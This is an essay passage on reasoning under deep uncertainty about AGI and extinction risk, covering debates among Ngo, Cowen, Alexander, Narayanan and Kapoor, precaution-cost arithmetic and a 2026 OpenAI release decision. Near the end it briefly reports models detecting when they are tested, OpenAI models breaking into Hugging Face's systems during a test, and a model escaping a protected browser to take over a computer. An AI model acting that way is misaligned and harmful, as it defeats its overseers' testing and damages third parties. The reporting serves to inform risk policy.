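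Ngo says that the best way to give numbers would be to report three of them, for true, false and Knightian uncertainty. Suppose Dev relents and gives 40% to strong AGI by 2040, 20% to no strong AGI by then, and 40% to Knightian uncertainty. Ngo says that people usually add the Knightian share to whichever side they think doesn't have the burden of proof, which he admits is unprincipled. Dev would then report an 80% chance of AGI if he thinks its skeptics have to prove their case, and 40% if he thinks the people predicting it do.

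One reader replied that posts by Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, had already given good reasons not to treat Knightian uncertainty as special. Soares argued that people use the term for several ordinary limitations, such as failing to think of the right possibility or being unable to turn a vague feeling into an exact number. He is comfortable guessing that a tyrannosaur lived between 66 and 67 million years ago, but would rather not guess the minute of its birth. He thinks people should widen their error bars and expect surprises, and can do both with ordinary probabilities. For example, you can give a 50% chance to a cure for Alzheimer's disease within 70 years and expect to change that number a lot as you learn more.

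Ngo and Soares disagree less than it may seem. Ngo also puts numbers on his uncertainty and accepts that it can be reduced. But people can agree on this and still disagree about how much to allow for what they don't know. Ngo suggests judging this by the kind of evidence behind a view, such as how many successful predictions it has led to. Another reader doubted that better phrasing would help much, because people often really disagree about how to reason about AI.

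### Why can't anyone estimate this?

Several of Ngo's readers wanted people who claim Knightian uncertainty to explain why this particular question can't be estimated. One said that someone who gives a twelve-step argument about AI lets others attack each step, so those who reply that we can't know should give an argument that is just as open to attack.

The same reader gave pinball as an example of how to do this. Tiny errors in measuring the ball's position grow with each bounce. If each bounce made the error ten times larger, an error of a thousandth of a millimetre would grow to ten centimetres after five bounces. This explains why nobody can predict the ball's path, roughly when prediction fails, and what would help. Measuring ten times more accurately would let us predict one more bounce. People can still know other things about the game. For example, a skilled player can keep the ball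 in play for a long time without predicting its whole path.

Someone else objected that a number means nothing if the speaker doesn't explain where it came from. That is fair, and Ben should explain his 50% if he wants others to take it seriously. But he may have good reasons for it even if he hasn't explained them.

### Telling a reason from an excuse

An uncertainty-only response to an argument is one that says only that nobody can know, without naming a faulty premise or giving a probability. The pinball example and the disputes about Knightian uncertainty suggest some questions to ask about such responses:

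- Does the speaker give a reason for the ignorance?
- Do they say what evidence would reduce it?
- Do they apply it equally to claims they like?
- Does it fit their other forecasts and choices?
- Do they answer the premises of the argument they reject?

Chalmers's emulation argument concludes that human-level AI will exist within centuries unless something prevents it. A poor reply would be that nobody can predict what will happen with AGI because there are too many possibilities. One of Ngo's readers gave nearly this reply as an example of an invalid argument.

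Some things are predictable even when there are many possibilities. A pack of cards has about 8 × 10<sup>67</sup> possible orders, but the chance that the top card of a shuffled pack is a heart is still one in four. And there will always be a great many possible futures, so the speaker hasn't described any evidence that could make us less ignorant.

One could give the same reply to Landgrebe and Smith's argument that AGI is impossible. People who use it against only one side probably have another reason they haven't mentioned. They may also be making forecasts without noticing. If they tell their children to train for a job because machines will never be able to do it, they are relying on a prediction about the next forty years. That is inconsistent, but the mistake could be the career advice rather than their view of AGI. The reply's worst fault is that it doesn't identify which of Chalmers's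 premises is in doubt.

Here is a better reply that doesn't claim to know any more about the future:

I don't know whether people will be able to emulate a brain within centuries, because nobody knows how much of its detail matters. They might manage it if copying the neurons and their connections is enough, but they probably never will if they also have to copy the state of every molecule. Researchers could learn more by trying to copy the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* and checking whether the copy learns and behaves like a worm. Until researchers know how much detail is enough, I wouldn't call emulation inevitable or impossible.

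This speaker tells Chalmers which premise is in doubt and why, without giving a probability or calling any premise false. Chalmers could answer that most of the molecular detail probably doesn't matter. If he is right, the speaker should become less uncertain. A reply that passes these tests may still be wrong, but it gives the other side something to discuss. Someone who answered Chalmers only by saying that the field is immature would fail the tests, because immaturity alone doesn't explain why nobody can answer this particular question.

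### When nobody owes a number

Dev can still be right to refuse, because even when the question is clear, he may have no reason to prefer any particular number. Suppose all he knows about strong AGI is that training it would take between 1 and 100 times as much computation as the largest training run so far. If he treats equal-sized parts of that range as equally likely, the probability that 10 times as much would be enough is 9 out of 99, or about 9%. If he treats a requirement of 1 to 10 times as just as likely as one of 10 to 100 times, the probability is 50%. Raleigh cites an argument that when people can divide up the possibilities in more than one way, they should sometimes have no credence at all.

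Dev could give other people some information by stating a range of 9% to 50%, although there may be other ways to divide up the possibilities. He probably knows a little more than this. AI systems have tended to improve by similar amounts each time companies multiply the computation, which is a reason to prefer the second method. Without such a reason, he could fairly refuse to give one number, and he could explain why.

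Badly defined questions are an even better reason to refuse. If somebody asks Dev for the probability that AGI will exist by 2030 without defining AGI, he might put it at 90% on one definition and 10% on another. He could average these and say 50%, but nobody could check whether that was a good forecast. Asking which definition they mean or giving both numbers would be much more useful.

Suspending judgement may be the wrong response to some of these questions too. Friedman points out that if you think there is no fact of the matter about whether Rick is tall, you think neither answer is true, which is different from being agnostic. Similarly, someone who thinks "AGI" has no definite meaning shouldn't say we don't know whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI, because that suggests there is something to find out.

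But people can fix a badly defined question by asking about a specific task instead, such as booking a flight to Paris. If Dev won't give a number for that either, he can't attribute his refusal to the vagueness of "AGI".

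## What follows for action when nobody knows

Dev has to choose even if he refuses to give a number. A government that waits for better evidence about AI lets companies keep developing it, and one that restricts them gives up some of what they would have built. In 2023 two well-known bloggers argued about how uncertainty should affect that choice.

### Taking the plunge

The economist Tyler Cowen argued in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023) that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of AI. Nobody who saw the first printing presses had any real idea what they would lead to. The press made the scientific revolution possible, but it also led to the writings of Lenin and Hitler, and Cowen thinks that anyone redoing history would still choose to have it. He recommends responding to predictions of a high risk of extinction from AGI with "radical agnosticism",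 which treats every specific scenario as pretty unlikely, rather than arguing with them on their own terms. He also distrusts long arguments about the subject. He thinks people become more pessimistic the longer they argue, because destruction is much easier to describe than a complicated future in which everything holds together.

Cowen then considers the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He replies that staying on the ground is not an option. Most living Americans have known only relative safety and fairly slow technological change, and he thinks this period is ending anyway, so people should at least get something for the upheaval. AI could make intelligence widely available, help with other existential risks and prolong American dominance. If America waited, it might face a Chinese version of the alignment problem instead, and he sees no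 prospect of international cooperation. He concludes that "we should take the plunge", although he supports work on alignment and has funded some of it.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who often writes about AI, replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (MR is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution). The fallacy is to argue that because we have no idea how something will go, it will be fine.

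Cowen doesn't quite take that step. He expects the good to considerably outweigh the bad, but he also expects a lot of disruption and never says extinction is impossible. His case for going ahead rests on the benefits, China and the claim that the quiet period is over. Alexander quotes him at length but leaves out the passage about the plane, where most of these reasons appear.

But Cowen's reasons are themselves forecasts. If nobody can predict even the medium-term effects of AI, then he can't know that it will prolong American dominance or do more good than harm. If he applied his agnosticism evenly, it would weaken his case for going ahead as well as the case for stopping. He has also signed a statement, discussed in a Cato Institute recording, that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could cause large-scale job displacement, so he evidently thinks some uncertain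 outcomes deserve attention.

An observation selection effect also weakens his historical examples, since nobody would be here to list a technology that had killed everybody.

### The alien starship

Alexander also looks for a better argument that Cowen might have had in mind. He imagines astronomers seeing a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody knows what will happen, but few people would find that uncertainty reassuring.

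Comparisons with the past can't settle how likely AI is to kill everyone unless somebody gives a reason for preferring one comparison over another. Someone might argue that we should assume AI won't kill everyone because things very rarely do, and point to a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture, none of which did. That comparison suggests a risk near 0%. Alexander answers that about a dozen human-like species have given rise to a more intelligent successor, and that each time the successor wiped out its predecessor, which suggests a risk near 100%.

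Radical agnosticism about particular stories of the aliens' visit doesn't make extinction unlikely. The aliens might be traders, scientists or missionaries, or the ship might be empty, and someone might say that extinction is only one of a hundred ways the visit could go. Cowen seems to mean something close to this when he calls extinction a distant possibility "just like every other future". But the number of scenarios depends on how finely one divides them. Suppose there are a hundred equally likely stories, and in thirty of them everyone dies, each time for a different reason. Each story has only a 1% chance, but the chance of extinction is 30%.

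The remaining option is to treat a risk as zero until someone proves it exists. Alexander recalls doctors saying in early 2020 that there was no evidence the new coronavirus could spread between people. There was no evidence that it couldn't, either, because nobody had studied the question.

Alexander puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 33%, and he says this estimate comes from thinking about the subject rather than from ignorance. He is less convincing when he says that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% chance, because that rule fails for the urn of red and blue marbles. Even a well-founded 33% wouldn't be enough to decide what to do, since the decision also depends on how well a precaution would work and what people would have to give up for it.

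### What a precaution is worth

Suppose an accident would cause a loss of 100, and all we know about its probability is that it lies between 1% and 30%. A precaution would certainly prevent it. Without the precaution, the average loss is somewhere between 1 and 30, so the precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the true figure. To find the probability at which it breaks even, divide its cost by the loss:

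| Cost of the precaution | Breaks even at | Worth taking if the risk is between 1% and 30%? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | Yes, across the whole range |
| 10 | 10% | Only if the risk is above 10% |
| 40 | 40% | No, anywhere in the range |

People whose estimates of the risk differ by a factor of thirty should all take the precaution if its cost is 0.5 and all refuse it if its cost is 40. In both cases they can decide without agreeing on the risk.

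At a cost of 10, their ignorance matters, and choosing a sensible-sounding rule doesn't get around it, because such rules give different answers. The midpoint of the range is 15.5%, which makes the precaution worth taking. Someone who thinks in multiples might instead use the geometric mean, which is as many times larger than 1% as it is smaller than 30%. That is about 5.5%, which makes the precaution not worth taking. If Carla judged by the worst case, she would assume 30% and take it. People who reach different decisions here may still agree completely about the evidence.

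Real precautions are rarely certain to work. If the one that costs 0.5 removes only a fifth of the risk, it breaks even at 2.5%, which is inside the range, so the decision to take even that precaution now depends on where in the range the truth lies. A precaution that increases the risk isn't worth taking even if it costs nothing. The cost also has to include any benefits people give up. Cowen thinks the benefits of AI are immense, so for him a long pause would cost far more than the 0.5 in the table. Someone who expects a pause to delay most of those benefits by only a few years will put the cost much lower.

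### Who has to prove what

Later in 2023, Cowen argued in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* that people who fear extinction have to make a more convincing case, and are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state because of a risk that is far from certain. Narayanan and Kapoor developed a similar view in much more detail in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They accept forecasting extinction as an academic exercise but object to governments relying on the results, because they see only three ways a forecaster could convince a sceptic and don't think any of them works here.

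One way to estimate a probability is to count past cases. Insurers can estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, but nothing in the past is similar enough to extinction caused by AI.

Another way to estimate the chance of an unprecedented event is to calculate it from a theory. Scientists can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact large enough to end civilisation, even though nobody has recorded one, because people have seen thousands of small impacts and physics relates an asteroid's size to how often one hits and how much damage it does. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI and the institutions that govern it.

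That leaves estimates based on personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record isn't enough reason to trust a forecaster on very small risks, because it can't show whether the forecaster exaggerates them. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. For a risk of one in a million, the second forecaster's estimate would be 10,000 times too high, yet on ordinary questions the two would give almost identical answers. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the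 first forecaster would score better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

Those numbers are so enormous because the two people forecast different events and only one event in a hundred is rare enough to matter. If both forecast the same two thousand events, each with a true chance below 1%, the first scoring rule would probably identify the better forecaster. But Narayanan and Kapoor would still have a good objection, because someone who forecasts rare floods well may have no special skill at forecasting AI.

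Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on political grounds that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They conclude that anyone who wants to restrict AI must justify their probabilities to a higher standard than opponents who give low ones. They call this burden "asymmetric".

A burden of proof is a rule about what to do, and it doesn't make either side's belief more likely to be true. A criminal court acquits someone who is probably guilty if reasonable doubt remains, because convicting the innocent seems worse than freeing the guilty. For new medicines, most countries reverse the burden and require companies to show that a drug is safe before selling it. People who want proof that AI is dangerous before restricting it can cite the first precedent, and people who want proof that it is safe before allowing it can cite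 the second. They disagree partly about which mistake would be worse. Probabilities can't settle that question, although the size of the possible loss is clearly relevant.

But a large enough loss can justify a precaution at almost any risk. If the loss in the example were a million instead of 100, the precaution costing 10 would break even at a risk of 0.001%. If extinction counts as infinitely bad, any precaution is worth taking, however small the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is enough reason to believe in God. They are right to distrust such reasoning, since it would justify contradictory precautions against any number of invented disasters. But this objection doesn't apply to people who think the risk is 5% or 10%, because they can argue for precautions without assuming an enormous or infinite loss.

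### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that putting probabilities on unique events is useful and can help with policy. She discloses that she works for Metaculus, a forecasting website. Her conclusion is easiest to defend for decisions like whether to take the precaution that costs 10. Someone who rejects that precaution because of its cost acts as if the risk were below 10%, whether or not they state a number. Stating the number at least lets others ask where it came from. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that a government may reject the precaution because it has no right to impose it, a reason that doesn't imply any probability.

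Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is harder to defend where it makes its own forecasts. They say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. One reader asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. They might have evidence about the effects of particular restrictions, and they promised to argue the point in a later essay. But they can't support it by saying that the probabilities are unreliable, because that would count equally against their own claim.

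Another reader pointed out that a policymaker needs to know how much a policy would change the risk. The chance that an asteroid destroys civilisation might be close to zero because people would deflect it, but that would be no reason to stop preparing. We can estimate how dangerous asteroids would be if people did nothing, but we can't do the same for AI, because companies try to make their systems controllable anyway in order to sell them. The reader concluded that probabilities of extinction from AI are entirely useless.

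That goes too far, because a government can compare its present policy with the one it is considering, without having to imagine a world with no safety work. If the risk were 5% under present rules and 4% under stricter ones, the stricter rules would reduce the average loss in the example by 1, so they would be worth adopting at a cost of 0.5. But estimating a difference of one percentage point is even harder than estimating the 5%.

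### Measures that help either way

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt measures that suit a wide range of risk estimates and that do more good than harm "even if the risk is negligible". Protecting hospitals and power stations from hackers is probably one such measure, since human criminals attack them too. People can support it whether they put the risk at 0.01% or 30%.

Their condition is stricter than it may seem. The precaution that costs 0.5 is worth taking if the risk is anywhere between 1% and 30%, but it fails the condition because it wastes 0.5 if the risk is negligible. Most insurance fails for the same reason. People get nothing back from insuring a house that never burns down, but they usually still think the insurance is worth buying.

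The reader who asked about restrictions suggested adding a matching condition that measures should also do more good than harm if the risk is high. Protecting hospitals meets that condition too. But if the risk is 30%, protecting hospitals would be far from enough, and any measure strong enough to make much difference would probably be expensive. So looking for measures everyone can accept is a good start, but it won't resolve the disagreement about the expensive ones.

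### Acting before the evidence is in

Governments also have to decide when to act. AI systems improve from month to month, while evidence about their risks appears slowly and major laws take years. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, but one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave society unprotected when harm comes. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) called this an "evidence dilemma", and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) applied it to state policy. Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, also describes the dilemma. It makes no policy recommendations, and its contributors disagree on some points. Kapoor was one of its writers and Narayanan a senior adviser, so one can take the dilemma seriously without trusting anyone's probability of extinction.

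Waiting is often the right choice. Suppose the risk in the earlier example is equally likely to be 1% or 30%, and a study costing 1 would reveal which. Taking the precaution at once costs 10, and never taking it costs 15.5 on average. Waiting for the study costs only 6.5 on average, which is 1 for the study plus an even chance of paying 10 for the precaution or accepting an average loss of 1.

But this assumes that the accident can't happen before the study is finished. If half the danger comes before then, the average loss from waiting is about 13, and it is better to act at once. People who want to wait for evidence about AI therefore need to say when they expect it and why it would come before the harm.

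Bengio and colleagues give several reasons why evidence may come late. Tests before release don't reliably predict how a system will behave in use, and some models can detect when they are being tested. Companies also keep much of what they know to themselves.

One way to ease the dilemma is to agree in advance on what will trigger action. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, some frameworks require specific measures when there is new evidence of a risk, while others require a developer to provide evidence of safety before releasing a model. When tests are inconclusive, the first kind lets a developer carry on until someone finds a problem, while the second makes it stop until it can show that there isn't one. Several companies took a middle course in 2025. Their tests couldn't rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons, so they released the models with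 extra safeguards.

### "Cannot rule out"

OpenAI faced a similar decision in August 2026, a month before it released GPT-6 Astra. Its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules first published in 2023, rates a model's cybersecurity ability as "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that after a few days of tests the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI tightened security and monitoring, and paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown.

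Uncertainty can evidently be a reason to act, but "cannot rule out" means little by itself, because people can rule out very little with certainty. OpenAI also had a definition of the danger, test results that pointed towards it and a list of what to do about it, and further tests could change its conclusion. Someone who says only that AI might be dangerous, or that it might be fine, offers none of these.

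OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that securing the company's research had caused great cost and delay, and that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. OpenAI also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. The slowdown was only partly a response to uncertainty about Astra. OpenAI was also responding to a known incident in July, when other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test.

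By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on a test of exploiting known flaws. Because the answers might have leaked into its training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 flaws made public more recently. During this test Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. It also broke out of a well-protected web browser and took control of the computer.

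The August precautions could have been reasonable given what OpenAI knew at the time, even if Astra had turned out to be just below the threshold. So the outcome doesn't prove that the decision was right, just as a house fire doesn't prove that the owner was right to buy insurance.

OpenAI also wrote the rule, ran most of the tests and judged the results. Fortune (2025) reported that a revision of the framework allowed the company to consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one. Reaching the threshold did not prevent a release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning. The company had added protections against harmful cyber use and judged them sufficient, and it initially limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

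None of this shows whether Astra is AGI or whether AGI is close, because the threshold concerns only the ability to break into computers. The episode doesn't favour Alexander over Cowen either. Cowen said that people can predict the short-term effects of a new technology, if imperfectly, and a test of what a model can do this month is a very short-term forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor could also accept the decision, because it relied on test results rather than on anyone's estimate of the probability of extinction.

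Deciding what to do is harder when no such test exists. OpenAI took 25 days to go from "cannot rule out" to a firm answer about hacking. Nobody knows how to run an equivalent test for an existential catastrophe, so a government that paused AI development until it could rule one out would have no way to tell when to end the pause.
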